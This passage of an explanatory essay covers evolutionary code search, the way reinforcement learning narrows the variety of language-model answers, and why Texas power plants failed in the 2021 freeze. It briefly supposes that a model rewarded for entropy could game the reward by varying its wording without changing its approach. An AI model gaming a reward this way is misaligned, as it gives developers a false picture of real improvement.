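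Researchers can test whether archives and islands help by running an *ablation*, in which they remove part of a system and measure the effect. This gives better evidence than designers' confidence in those methods. AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution in its developers' tests, but removing evolution took away both variety and the ability to build on earlier programs, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

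*CodeEvolve* (2025) uses AlphaEvolve's benchmark problems to compare its full system with a simpler evolutionary version and with repeated requests to improve the same starting program. When packing 32 circles into a square, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26 circles, the simpler version needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full one.

The simpler version lacked several components, so this difference does not measure the effect of the archive alone. Other tests come closer to isolating that effect. Versions that showed the model only a program's own ancestors never beat AlphaEvolve, while some that showed it other programs and no ancestors did. In further ablations, MAP-Elites and the pattern of migration between islands were also important for beating AlphaEvolve.

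The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia, applies the same idea to coding agents, programs that use a language model to write software. Each agent modifies its own code, and the system tests the result on coding benchmarks. A new version can branch from any agent in the archive, not just the latest or the best. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, this helps the search avoid getting trapped in poor designs. In an experiment, a version that kept no archive and always modified its latest agent did significantly worse. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the method as still expensive to run.

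*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) examines the software around the model in such systems, including archives and islands, and concludes that no one arrangement is best for every problem. This fits the earlier experiments, since variety helps little when following the score leads directly to a good solution.

A newer approach changes the test as the candidates improve. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a system, which the researchers call preliminary, that evolves coding agents and their evaluators together. Changing the test may stop the population from settling on one way to score well. But Lehman and Stanley report that earlier attempts at such arms races often produced mediocre results or cycled without progress, and that sometimes one side got so far ahead that the other stopped improving.

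An archive can preserve only the variety that the language model produces, and trained models often give a narrow range of answers. Most studies of convergence in these systems have not separated this limit from the effect of selection. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) does so by turning selection off and having several models rewrite small programs repeatedly. If a model keeps returning to similar programs even without selection, adding islands will do little to increase variety.

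## Language models that lose variety as their scores rise

Developers build a language model in two stages. *Pre-training* on a large body of text produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any text. *Post-training* then makes it more accurate and useful. During post-training, the model's average score usually rises while its answers to the same question become more alike.

Losing variety matters because a model can attempt a question many times. If a program can check the results, one correct attempt in a hundred may be enough, but repeating the same wrong answer a hundred times doesn't help.

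### Training on answers that a program can check

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same question. Together, these probabilities make up the model's *policy*.

The policy's *entropy* measures how evenly it spreads its probability:

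H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy (H) is zero when one option is certain and about 0.69 when two options are equally likely. The effective number of options is e^H, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, often eight, and the program rewards the correct attempts. GRPO, a common method, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none differs from the average, so the group provides no training signal.

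The objective is the average chance of success on a single try, called *pass@1*. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers average this over many problems. Standard training rewards only pass@1.

### Why the favourite method wins

Suppose a model faces two problems, A and B, that look so similar that it chooses methods with the same probabilities for both. It uses a common method half the time, a rare method a tenth of the time, and methods that solve neither problem the rest of the time. The common method solves only A and the rare method solves only B. The model therefore solves A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1, so its average pass@1 is 0.30.

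The two working methods are equally valuable, since each solves one problem of the two. But the model uses the common method five times as often, so training finds five times as many successes to reinforce. In a simplified version of the training, each method has a score that determines its probability, and each update changes that score in proportion to

(how often the model uses the method) × (the method's average reward − the average reward of all attempts)

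Both working methods earn 0.5 on average, 0.2 above the overall average of 0.30. So the common method's score rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 units, and the rare method's by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The table shows this process in very small steps.

| Common method | Rare method | Useless methods | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 60% | 10.1% | 29.9% | 0.35 | 0.91 |
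| 70% | 9.5% | 20.5% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 8.2% | 11.8% | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At first, training makes both working methods more likely and the useless ones less likely. As the useless methods become scarce, the common working method also takes probability from the rare one, and with enough training the model approaches the last row. Pass@1 then reaches 0.50, but pass@16 has fallen from 0.91 to 0.50 because no number of tries will solve B. The trained model does better with one or two tries, but with three the untrained model already leads by 0.57 to 0.50.

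A model that used each working method half the time would also have a pass@1 of 0.50 and a pass@16 of almost 1. The objective gives both models the same score, so optimising for it does nothing to preserve the rare method.

The rare method need not disappear. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyses an ideal update that raises the reward while keeping the model close to its current policy. It proves that this update multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor. In the example, the two working methods would keep their five-to-one ratio and end at 83% and 17%, and pass@16 would rise to 0.97.

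Real training departs from this ideal partly because models learn from small random samples. Suppose two equally good answers each have a probability of 50%, and chance moves them to 60% and 40%. Each answer is equally likely to gain, so its average probability is still 50%. But entropy falls whichever one gains, and the next round starts from the less even split. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this noise lowers expected entropy even when every answer receives the same reward. Genetic drift removes variety from evolving populations in a similar way.

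### Falling entropy and crossing curves

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in training unless researchers intervened, and that scores then levelled off. They fitted the relationship with

R = −a e^H + b

where R is the score, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Each reduction of one in the effective number of options adds a to the score. At zero entropy, e^H is 1 and the predicted score reaches its ceiling of b − a. By this equation, a run whose entropy has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1 has already made 87% of its possible gain.

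They explain the fall in entropy with a *covariance*, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy falls when training mostly reinforces tokens that were already likely, and the covariance between a token's probability and its reinforcement stayed mostly positive throughout their runs. The equation describes runs without entropy control, so a different training method could follow another curve.

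In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families, sizes and training methods. The trained models did better when given one try, but the base models did better when given many. The researchers concluded that the base models already contained all the reasoning paths that the trained models used.

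Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measured such a crossing on 500 mathematics problems by comparing a 7-billion-parameter base model with the same model after GRPO.

| Number of tries | Problems solved, base model | Problems solved, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
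| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% |

Training raises the score with one try much more than it lowers the score with 256 tries. The trained model is therefore better for someone who reads only one answer, though the base model may suit a user who can check hundreds.

### Where post-training removes variety

Reinforcement learning is usually the last of three steps in post-training. The first is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The second is preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely.

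*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release the intermediate versions, to find out which step removes variety. The study collected 16 answers to each question across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

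| Version | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons in writing before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitation training. The Think version learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two other models, and a model that successfully imitates a narrow set of examples produces a similarly narrow range of outputs. The Instruct version started from the Think version as it was after imitation training, then trained on examples from a wider range of sources and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. Preference training later removed much of that gain.

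The researchers also stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell, but variety did not return, so the loss came from training, not the format of the answers.

Taking a majority vote is a common way to use repeated answers, but it does little to correct a mistake that near-identical answers share. With 16 answers to school mathematics problems, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4. On questions about popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

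Longer training on examples can also leave a model with less variety for reinforcement learning to use. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained a small programming model on the same examples for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes, then applied identical reinforcement learning to each version.

| Passes through the examples | Entropy before reinforcement learning | Pass@1 before reinforcement learning | Best pass@10 during reinforcement learning |
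|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The version with the highest score before reinforcement learning was the worst starting point for it. Aphale and Liu attribute this to groups of attempts that provide no signal. If the chance of success drops below 8.3%, more than half of all groups of eight attempts contain only failures. The 5.8-pass version's success rate fell to 2% during training.

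The size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table, because the test had only 40 problems. When the researchers made 128 attempts at each problem instead of 20, the scores of the versions with 1.0 and 5.8 passes were much closer after reinforcement learning, at 59.7% and 55.3%. A larger and more accurate model showed no reversal, probably because it succeeded often enough for most groups to contain both successes and failures.

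### Training past the useful point

Chen and colleagues call an update *overtraining* if it still narrows the model when the measure of interest can no longer improve much. For pass@256, training reaches this point very early. A problem that the model solves on 2% of tries already has a pass@256 of 99.4%, so solving it more often barely raises pass@256.

With eight attempts per problem, a single success suggests a success rate of about 12.5%, which puts pass@256 even closer to 100%. By this measure, almost every update that reinforces a correct answer is overtraining. Such updates can still reduce pass@256 on other problems, especially those the model rarely solves, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

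In the main experiment, the model went through about 7,500 mathematics problems 20 times. The share of training weight on problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder sets of problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

This experiment used one training set and a relatively small model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ with larger models and more varied problems.

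### A model that teaches itself

The training method also affects how much variety a model keeps. In *self-distillation*, one copy of a model acts as the teacher for another. The teacher's context includes a correct answer that the student produced earlier, and the teacher assigns probabilities to each token in the student's new attempts. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

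In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) compared self-distillation with GRPO on four sets of multiple-choice science questions. They ran each method three times on each of two models. In the version shown here, self-distillation used up to three correct answers per problem.

| Model | Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
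|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 73.4% | 78.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 68.7% | 75.3% |

In their review *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) describe the Qwen result as a rise in pass@1 from 71.9 to 73.4 and a fall in pass@16 from 83.6 to 78.5. The original study compares two separately trained models, although "rise" and "fall" suggest one model before and after training. The 1.5-point difference in pass@1 is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.0 between GRPO runs, but the difference in pass@16 is much larger than the variation between runs.

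Self-distillation favours common answers because the answer shown to the teacher is likely to be one that the student gives often. The teacher then assigns higher probabilities to new attempts that resemble that answer, so a correct attempt that uses an unusual method receives less reinforcement.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that this bias is part of the objective itself. Suppose one correct answer is initially k times as likely as another. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result keeps the ratio at k. In self-distillation with such a penalty, it becomes

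k × exp[d/(1 + β)]

β is the strength of the penalty, and d is how much more the teacher's examples raise the log-probability of the common answer than of the rare one. If k is 5, d is 1 and β is zero, the ratio grows from 5 to about 14. More careful sampling would reduce the loss caused by random noise, but it cannot remove this effect.

Pass@16 is an imperfect measure of variety on multiple-choice questions. If every question had four options, a model that guessed at random would get the right answer at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time. Some of GRPO's advantage may therefore come from less consistent guessing.

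The study's other experiment avoids this problem. A model had to find a path through a network of named points, where different routes passed through different categories of point, such as birds or fruits. Some training routes were short and others long. The researchers then removed a link from the routes to one of the two targets, so a model that had learned only the easy routes would fail. The self-distilled model solved none of these altered networks. Giving the teacher more varied solutions from other models did not restore the student's variety.

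### Entropy is a proxy too

Entropy depends on how uncertain a model is about each token, even when the choice of token doesn't affect how it solves the problem. Suppose one model always uses the same method but words it in eight equally likely ways, while another has two equally likely methods and one wording for each. The first model's entropy over complete answers is 2.08 nats and the second's is 0.69, but only the second can try another method when one fails.

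Nicolicioiu and colleagues found this mismatch in practice. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than those trained with GRPO but gained less from extra tries. In the path-finding task, adding a diversity reward to GRPO made models explore more categories, but average token entropy did not distinguish these models from those trained without the reward.

A model can vary its wording while its ideas become more alike. When Karouzos and colleagues asked models for short stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Language models acting as judges still preferred the trained model's stories more than 97% of the time.

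*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods and found that ranking them by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy or by pass@64. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model trained with it solved 71.0% of a set of mathematics problems when it always chose the most likely next token. Others kept more entropy but did not solve more problems.

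Entropy can still be a warning sign, as it was when Aphale and Liu compared versions of one model trained in the same way. It is less reliable for comparing different training methods. Rewarding entropy is also subject to Goodhart's law, because a model could earn the reward by varying its wording without changing its approach.

### How much of the lost variety was useful

A model should lose some variety as it improves, because wrong answers contribute to that variety. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes some of the fall in entropy to the model suppressing incorrect reasoning. In the worked example, if the model dropped the useless methods and split its attempts equally between the other two, entropy across the methods would fall from about 0.94 to 0.69.

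Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss was harmless by repeating their measurement on correct answers alone. Among these, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics and 38% on one programming test. Less than 10% remained on a second programming test, so nearly all the lost variety there came from removing mistakes. However, the Think model's correct programs were still more alike than the base model's on a measure of code structure.

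The higher variety of the RL-Zero models also came partly from errors. They solved about 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think. The share of variety they retained, also 93%, is therefore a poor guide to how much useful variety they kept.

Training can also make new problems solvable, even when pass@256 falls. Chen and colleagues identified problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them early in training, but as training continued it stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so the total fell.

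A model can fail a problem 256 times and still be capable of solving it. If its chance of success is 1 in 1,000 per try, it will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Before training, the model may already have had a small chance of solving some of the newly solved problems, and training then increased that chance.

A separate experiment gives stronger evidence. When the researchers trained only on problems left unsolved after eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder tests. Training only on problems solved more often generally lowered it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that ordinary training gets no successful example from the problems that most need new reasoning. It argues that controlling the order of the problems through a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model's limits.

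AI systems also proved major open theorems in 2026. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 AI agents had found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The 2025 curves cannot predict a fixed ceiling for such systems, because the curves came from other models that had far less computing power and usually worked alone. But the result does not show whether reinforcement learning created the necessary abilities or made existing ones easier to use. Variety may still matter, since thousands of agents are more useful if they try different things.

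### Comparing the remedies

One approach is to keep entropy high. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an entropy bonus that is adjusted during training to keep entropy above a chosen level. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports better results on complex reasoning after adding an entropy term to the signal that reinforces each token.

Cui and colleagues instead limit updates to the few tokens that reduce entropy most. Their Clip-Cov method ignores the updates for some of these tokens, while KL-Cov penalises large changes to them. According to *Recipe*, in the documentation for the training program verl, these methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% on a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4% on one with 32 billion. The gains were about 15% on two sets of competition problems.

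Later results were mixed. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, KL-Cov solved 94.0% of problems within 64 tries, compared with 92.6% for DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO. But in one Clip-Cov run, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% in 400 training steps. By then, nearly all attempts were failing, so the model had little signal to recover from.

DAPO raises the limit on how much an update can increase a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% relative increase, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. A higher limit lets the probability of rare tokens grow more in each update.

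Another approach is to penalise drift from the starting model. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this on a simple task with two equally rewarded groups of actions. With any penalty above zero, GRPO kept using both groups, but self-distillation settled on one group at every penalty strength they tried. A drift penalty can preserve remaining variety but cannot restore what earlier training removed, and it also failed to rescue Aphale and Liu's model after long imitation.

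An ordinary drift penalty also limits improvement, because it makes wrong answers harder to remove. Huang and colleagues propose a penalty that applies only to how the model divides its probability among correct answers. Training can then remove wrong answers without penalty while keeping several correct ones.

Training can also reward pass@k directly. The benefit of a small increase in a problem's success rate p is then proportional to

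k(1 − p)^(k−1)

For pass@16 in the worked example, this is 3.3 for problem B and 0.0005 for problem A, so almost all the training effort would go into B until the model solved it more often.

Chen and colleagues use this idea in a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating, which estimates the benefit from the number of successes in eight attempts. With their settings, a problem with no successes gets a weight of 6, one with a single success gets about 2.1, and problems with four or more get no updates. When every attempt fails, the method makes those wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers.

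They compared it with two simpler remedies. When training all the models in the table, they gave correct answers only 0.3 of their usual weight, so that penalties for wrong answers counted for more. In a separate comparison on the Olympiad problems, that change alone had raised pass@256 from 68.7% to 74.6%.

| Training | Olympiad problems: pass@1 | Olympiad problems: pass@256 | Science and engineering problems: pass@1 | Science and engineering problems: pass@256 |
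|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| 20 passes | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| Stop after 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Skip problems solved at least 6 times in 8 | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

Bayesian Boundary Gating matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 tries and kept most of the gain at one try. Its pass@1 was 1.4 to 1.8 points lower than with the full 20 passes. It also raised pass@256 by 10 points on a recent mathematics competition, but that is only three of the test's 30 questions.

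Rewarding rare answers, like novelty search, requires a definition of what counts as different. In the path-finding task, Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave an attempt a higher reward if other attempts in its group used none of the same categories. Models trained this way explored more routes and did better on the altered networks. The categories were easy to identify because the researchers had built the networks. For a mathematical proof, someone would have to decide whether two arguments use different ideas or only different words.

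Stopping early does not require such a definition. In the table, it recovered 3.7 of the 4.8 points of pass@256 that full training had lost on the Olympiad problems. It gave up 2.2 points of pass@1 and used a quarter of the training passes.

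## Texas power plants that were not prepared for cold

Competition between companies is also an optimiser, because profitable companies tend to grow while others shrink or close. In February 2021, power plants across Texas failed during a long freeze, and millions of people lost electricity. *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (2026), a review of research on power grids, attributes this partly to a market that gave companies too little reason to prepare for extreme cold. This is not a clear case of pruning, however, because the same market paid extremely high prices to any plant that kept running.

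### How Texas paid its generators

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that carries about 90% of the state's electricity, but it owns no power plants. Companies offer power for sale, and the price rises as power becomes scarce, up to a legal cap. The cap was $3,000 per megawatt-hour in February 2011 and $9,000 by 2021. A megawatt-hour is roughly what an American home uses in a month.

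ERCOT runs an *energy-only market*, which pays generators for the electricity they deliver. Some other grids also have a *capacity market*, which pays generators in advance for being available. ERCOT bought short-term reserves from plants that could quickly raise their output, but it made no separate payment for being ready for a freeze. A plant needed only in rare emergencies had to earn its money from high prices during those emergencies.

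### The warnings of 1989 and 2011

In 1989, cold weather forced ERCOT to use rolling blackouts across its whole system for the first time. The state's utility commission then advised plant operators to *winterise* their plants, or protect them against cold with measures such as insulation, heaters and windbreaks. The advice was voluntary, and operators stopped following it over the years. Many of the generators that failed in 1989 failed again in February 2011, according to FERC and NERC's *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011). FERC is the federal energy regulator, and NERC sets reliability standards for North American grids.

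ERCOT entered the 2011 freeze with 3,100 megawatts of quick reserves, more than the required 2,300. Over two days, 193 generating units failed or lost output, and at the worst point about a third of the fleet was unavailable. ERCOT cut 4,000 megawatts of demand, which affected 3.2 million customers. Nearly half of its *black-start units*, the generators that can restart the grid after a total blackout, were out of service or failed during the freeze.

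FERC and NERC recommended better insulation and heating, yearly staff training, and new plants designed for the lowest temperature recorded nearby. They judged that many of the repairs "would not be unduly expensive". But Golding, Kumar and Mertens point out in *Cost of Texas’ 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization* that Texas passed no law making winterising compulsory. Plant owners asked who would pay. In comments on a NERC cold-weather project, one respondent noted that the next such winter might be 30 years away and wanted to "apply our scarce dollars to other programs just as important".

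### The storm of February 2021

During the February 2021 freeze, 1,045 generating units in Texas and neighbouring states shut down, lost output or failed to start a total of 4,124 times, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). Freezing caused 44.2% of these failures, and fuel problems, mostly undelivered natural gas, caused 31.4%. Mechanical and electrical faults, which became more common as the temperature fell, caused another 21%.

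On the ERCOT grid, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable for more than two days, equal to nearly half of the highest winter demand the grid had ever met. Early on 15 February, the loss of generation pulled down the grid's *frequency*, the rate at which its current alternates. The frequency stayed below a certain threshold for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, another 17,000 megawatts of generation could have disconnected automatically, perhaps blacking out the whole grid. ERCOT prevented a collapse by cutting demand, eventually by 20,000 megawatts, and the cuts lasted nearly three days.

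More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the state health department's final count was 246 storm-related deaths. Hypothermia killed 161 people and carbon monoxide killed 19. Another 22 died on icy roads, so the power cuts did not cause all the deaths. The official count may also be too low. The Texas Tribune (2022) cites a BuzzFeed estimate that the true toll was four or five times the official one, which was then 151.

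Small parts caused many of the plant failures. A *sensing line* is a thin, water-filled tube that carries pressure readings to a plant's controls. If the water freezes, the controls receive a false reading and may shut the plant down. At an 899-megawatt gas unit in the region covering Louisiana and neighbouring states, six inches of uninsulated tubing helped to cut output by 238 megawatts and later to shut the unit down. FERC and NERC estimate that protecting instruments, sensing lines and wind-turbine blades from ice could have reduced the capacity affected by freezing in ERCOT by 67%.

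Many owners seem to have thought they were prepared. Across the region, 81% of the freezing failures happened at temperatures above the minimum the unit was supposedly designed for. In ERCOT, about 82% of the companies that had declared themselves ready for winter had at least one unit fail or lose output because of freezing. The design temperature was a proxy for readiness, and owners had few chances to find out that it was wrong during years of mild weather.

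### What winterising would have cost

Golding and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compared the cost of winterising with the value of the electricity customers lost. They assumed an average cut of 14,000 megawatts for 70.5 hours, or 987,000 megawatt-hours, and valued the loss at $4.3 billion. If such a freeze comes once a decade, it is worth spending up to $430 million a year to prevent the loss.

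| Measure | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Winterise all 162 gas-fired plants | Up to $95 million, once |
| Winterise new oil and gas wells | $85 million to $200 million a year |
| Factory-heated blades for a wind turbine | $400,000 per turbine |

The first two measures fit easily within the limit. Heated blades for all 13,000 wind turbines would cost $5.2 billion and could not be added to existing turbines, but coatings and cold-weather lubricants would prevent most icing for less.

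The limit of $430 million is probably too low. It is based on a value of $6,733 per lost megawatt-hour for businesses but only $117.60 for households. At the household rate, a family that normally uses one kilowatt would lose about $8 from 70.5 hours without power, which excludes burst pipes, illness and death. The same economists cite early estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion for the storm's total cost to the Texas economy, though some of that damage would have happened even with the power on.

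In *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky*, Gruber, Gauster and colleagues (2021) simulated how the 2021 power system would have coped with the weather of the previous 71 years. They found nine severe shortages, the largest in 2021. Valuing lost power at the $9,000 cap, they estimated that full winterising would prevent losses with a present value of $11.7 billion over 30 years. Leaving out the 2021 storm reduced the estimate to $9.2 billion, so the investment made sense even before the storm.

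Their cost estimates are much higher than those from Dallas. Winterising existing gas wells and plants together would cost about $450 million per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). At that price, it was worth protecting about 13 of the 20 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that failed. Coal plants and wind turbines were cheaper to protect, and it was worth winterising all of those that failed.

### El Paso and the neighbouring grids

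El Paso is in Texas but outside ERCOT, and people often cite it as proof that preparation works. El Paso Electric had to use rolling blackouts in 2011, then spent $4.5 million repairing and winterising three old plants. It also built a new plant with equipment that can withstand −10°F, according to The Texas Tribune's *You might have heard that Texas has its own power grid* (2021). In 2021 the city avoided the huge power cuts that occurred elsewhere in the state.

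But the 2021 freeze was milder in El Paso than the 2011 one. The city's temperature fell to 1°F in February 2011, according to the National Weather Service's *Temperature extremes for El Paso, Texas for February*, but only to the teens in 2021. El Paso Times' *Electricity primer* (2021) reports that the city's demand peaked at about 1,130 megawatts, close to its usual winter level and about half its summer record. The company also bought power through the western grid, and its new plant could burn oil when gas ran short. Preparation probably helped, but this comparison can't show how much.

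El Paso's history also counts against blaming energy-only markets alone. El Paso Electric failed in 2011 even though it is a *vertically integrated* utility, which generates power and delivers it to its own customers instead of competing in a market like ERCOT's.

The grids next to ERCOT provide a broader comparison. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) covers Oklahoma, Kansas and other states to the north. MISO South covers Louisiana and parts of nearby states. Regulated utilities own much of the generation in both grids.

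| Grid | Average capacity unavailable at the worst of the storm | Share of failures caused by freezing | Units without a winter plan | Largest cut due to lack of generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 34,000 MW | 48% | 7% | 20,000 MW |
| SPP | 20,000 MW | 36% | 15% | 2,718 MW |
| MISO South | 14,500 MW | 45% | 4% | 700 MW |

Plants in all three grids were badly prepared, so paying generators differently would not have been enough to solve the problem. The neighbouring grids cut far less demand, partly because they could import nearly 13,000 megawatts from further east, where it was warmer. ERCOT's links to other grids could carry at most 1,220 megawatts. Strong links are also a form of redundancy. However, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *How Texas electricity regulators can use markets*, they would bring Texas little benefit most of the time, and bad weather can hit neighbouring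 grids too.

### Why high prices were not enough

Carnegie Mellon's article also argues that no other American market gave generators better incentives to perform. For example, a 100-megawatt plant that ran for 70.5 hours at the $9,000 cap would earn about $63 million, before paying for fuel. The Dallas estimate for winterising the average gas-fired plant is at most about $600,000. So generators' profits in the Texas market did include a large part of the benefit of being prepared.

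The table shows how the expected yearly gain from keeping this plant running depends on what its owner takes into account. In the first row, lost power is worth ten times the cap, roughly the storm's estimated total cost divided by the electricity lost. Each later row keeps the assumptions above it and adds one.

| What the owner takes into account | Expected gain per year |
|---|---|
| All losses to customers, with one freeze every 10 years | $63 million |
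| Only the plant's own revenue at the price cap | $6.3 million |
| Gas arrives in only half of all freezes | $3.2 million |
| A freeze comes only once every 30 years | $1.1 million |

Basic equipment for the plant costs about $40,000 a year when spread over 30 years at 5% interest, so it is worth buying even in the last row. Gruber and colleagues estimate that also protecting the gas wells would cost about $2.9 million a year, which is worthwhile in the first row but not in the last.

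Owners must therefore have had another reason for neglecting the cheap measures. They probably believed that their plants could already withstand the cold, so they saw no need to spend more. The market gave them only weak incentives to take the expensive measures, for several reasons.

The first is that freezes are rare. At a rate of nine severe shortages in 71 years, about half of all five-year periods would have none. During such a period, a company that skips winterising earns more than an identical competitor that pays for it, just as the design without a spare part usually won a five-year comparison. It can use the extra money to expand or buy the competitor. Gruber and colleagues calculate a 1.7% chance of 30 years without a shortage, in which case the investment would never pay off.

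Investors may also demand extra compensation for such an uncertain return. Mays, Craig and colleagues analyse energy-only markets, assuming that investors dislike risk and cannot trade all of it away. A plant owner could sell customers a long-term guarantee of power during freezes, which would turn a rare windfall into a steady income. If too few customers buy such guarantees, the owner keeps the risk and may not invest.

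Customers also bear most of the losses when a plant fails. A household without heat loses far more than the price of the missing electricity, and the plant's owner does not normally have to compensate it. The owner is in the same position as an operator who removes a spare part because others bear most of the losses from failures. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that voluntarily protects its customers has costs that its competitors avoid.

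A generator that has sold power in advance can also lose heavily when its plant fails, because it must buy replacement power at the market price. But limited liability caps its shareholders' loss. Suppose a company worth $20 million has sold the full output of the 100-megawatt plant. A failure throughout the storm would cost the company about $63 million, but its shareholders could lose only $20 million. With one freeze every ten years, their expected loss is $2 million a year instead of $6.3 million, and creditors or other companies in the market bear the rest.

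The gas supply was also vulnerable to cold. Water that comes up with the gas can freeze and block a well. At the lowest point, gas production in Texas was 70% below its January average. High electricity prices rewarded well owners only indirectly, through the price of gas. Even a perfectly insulated gas-fired plant could not run without fuel. Plants could pay for *firm* contracts, which give them priority for gas and pipeline space, but only 29% of the gas-fired units that failed for lack of fuel had firm contracts for both. These contracts are another resilience measure that costs money every year and seldom seems necessary.

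The power cuts then worsened the gas shortage. Many gas facilities had never registered as critical customers, so grid companies cut off their electricity along with other customers'. Golding and colleagues thought these cuts disrupted gas supplies more than freezing did. FERC and NERC, with more data, attribute 58% of the fall in production to freezing and other weather problems and less than a quarter to lost power. They found that 60% of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had them before the deliberate power cuts began. Registering the gas facilities would have cost very little, so cost-cutting does not explain the failure to do so.

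Pruning is therefore only part of the explanation. The clearest example of it is the protection that plants let lapse after 1989. Leaving out expensive protection for gas supplies is another example, because much of its benefit went to other people. But plants also failed because their owners wrongly thought they were ready, and an owner who makes that mistake will not respond to a higher price.

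### A rule for one failure at a time

Grid operators must run the grid so that suddenly losing any one large generator or transmission line does not cause a chain of further failures. Engineers call this the *N − 1 rule*, because a grid with N components must still work with N − 1. The rule is a constraint, like the fail-safe rule for trusses, and operators do not rely on prices to protect against such a loss.

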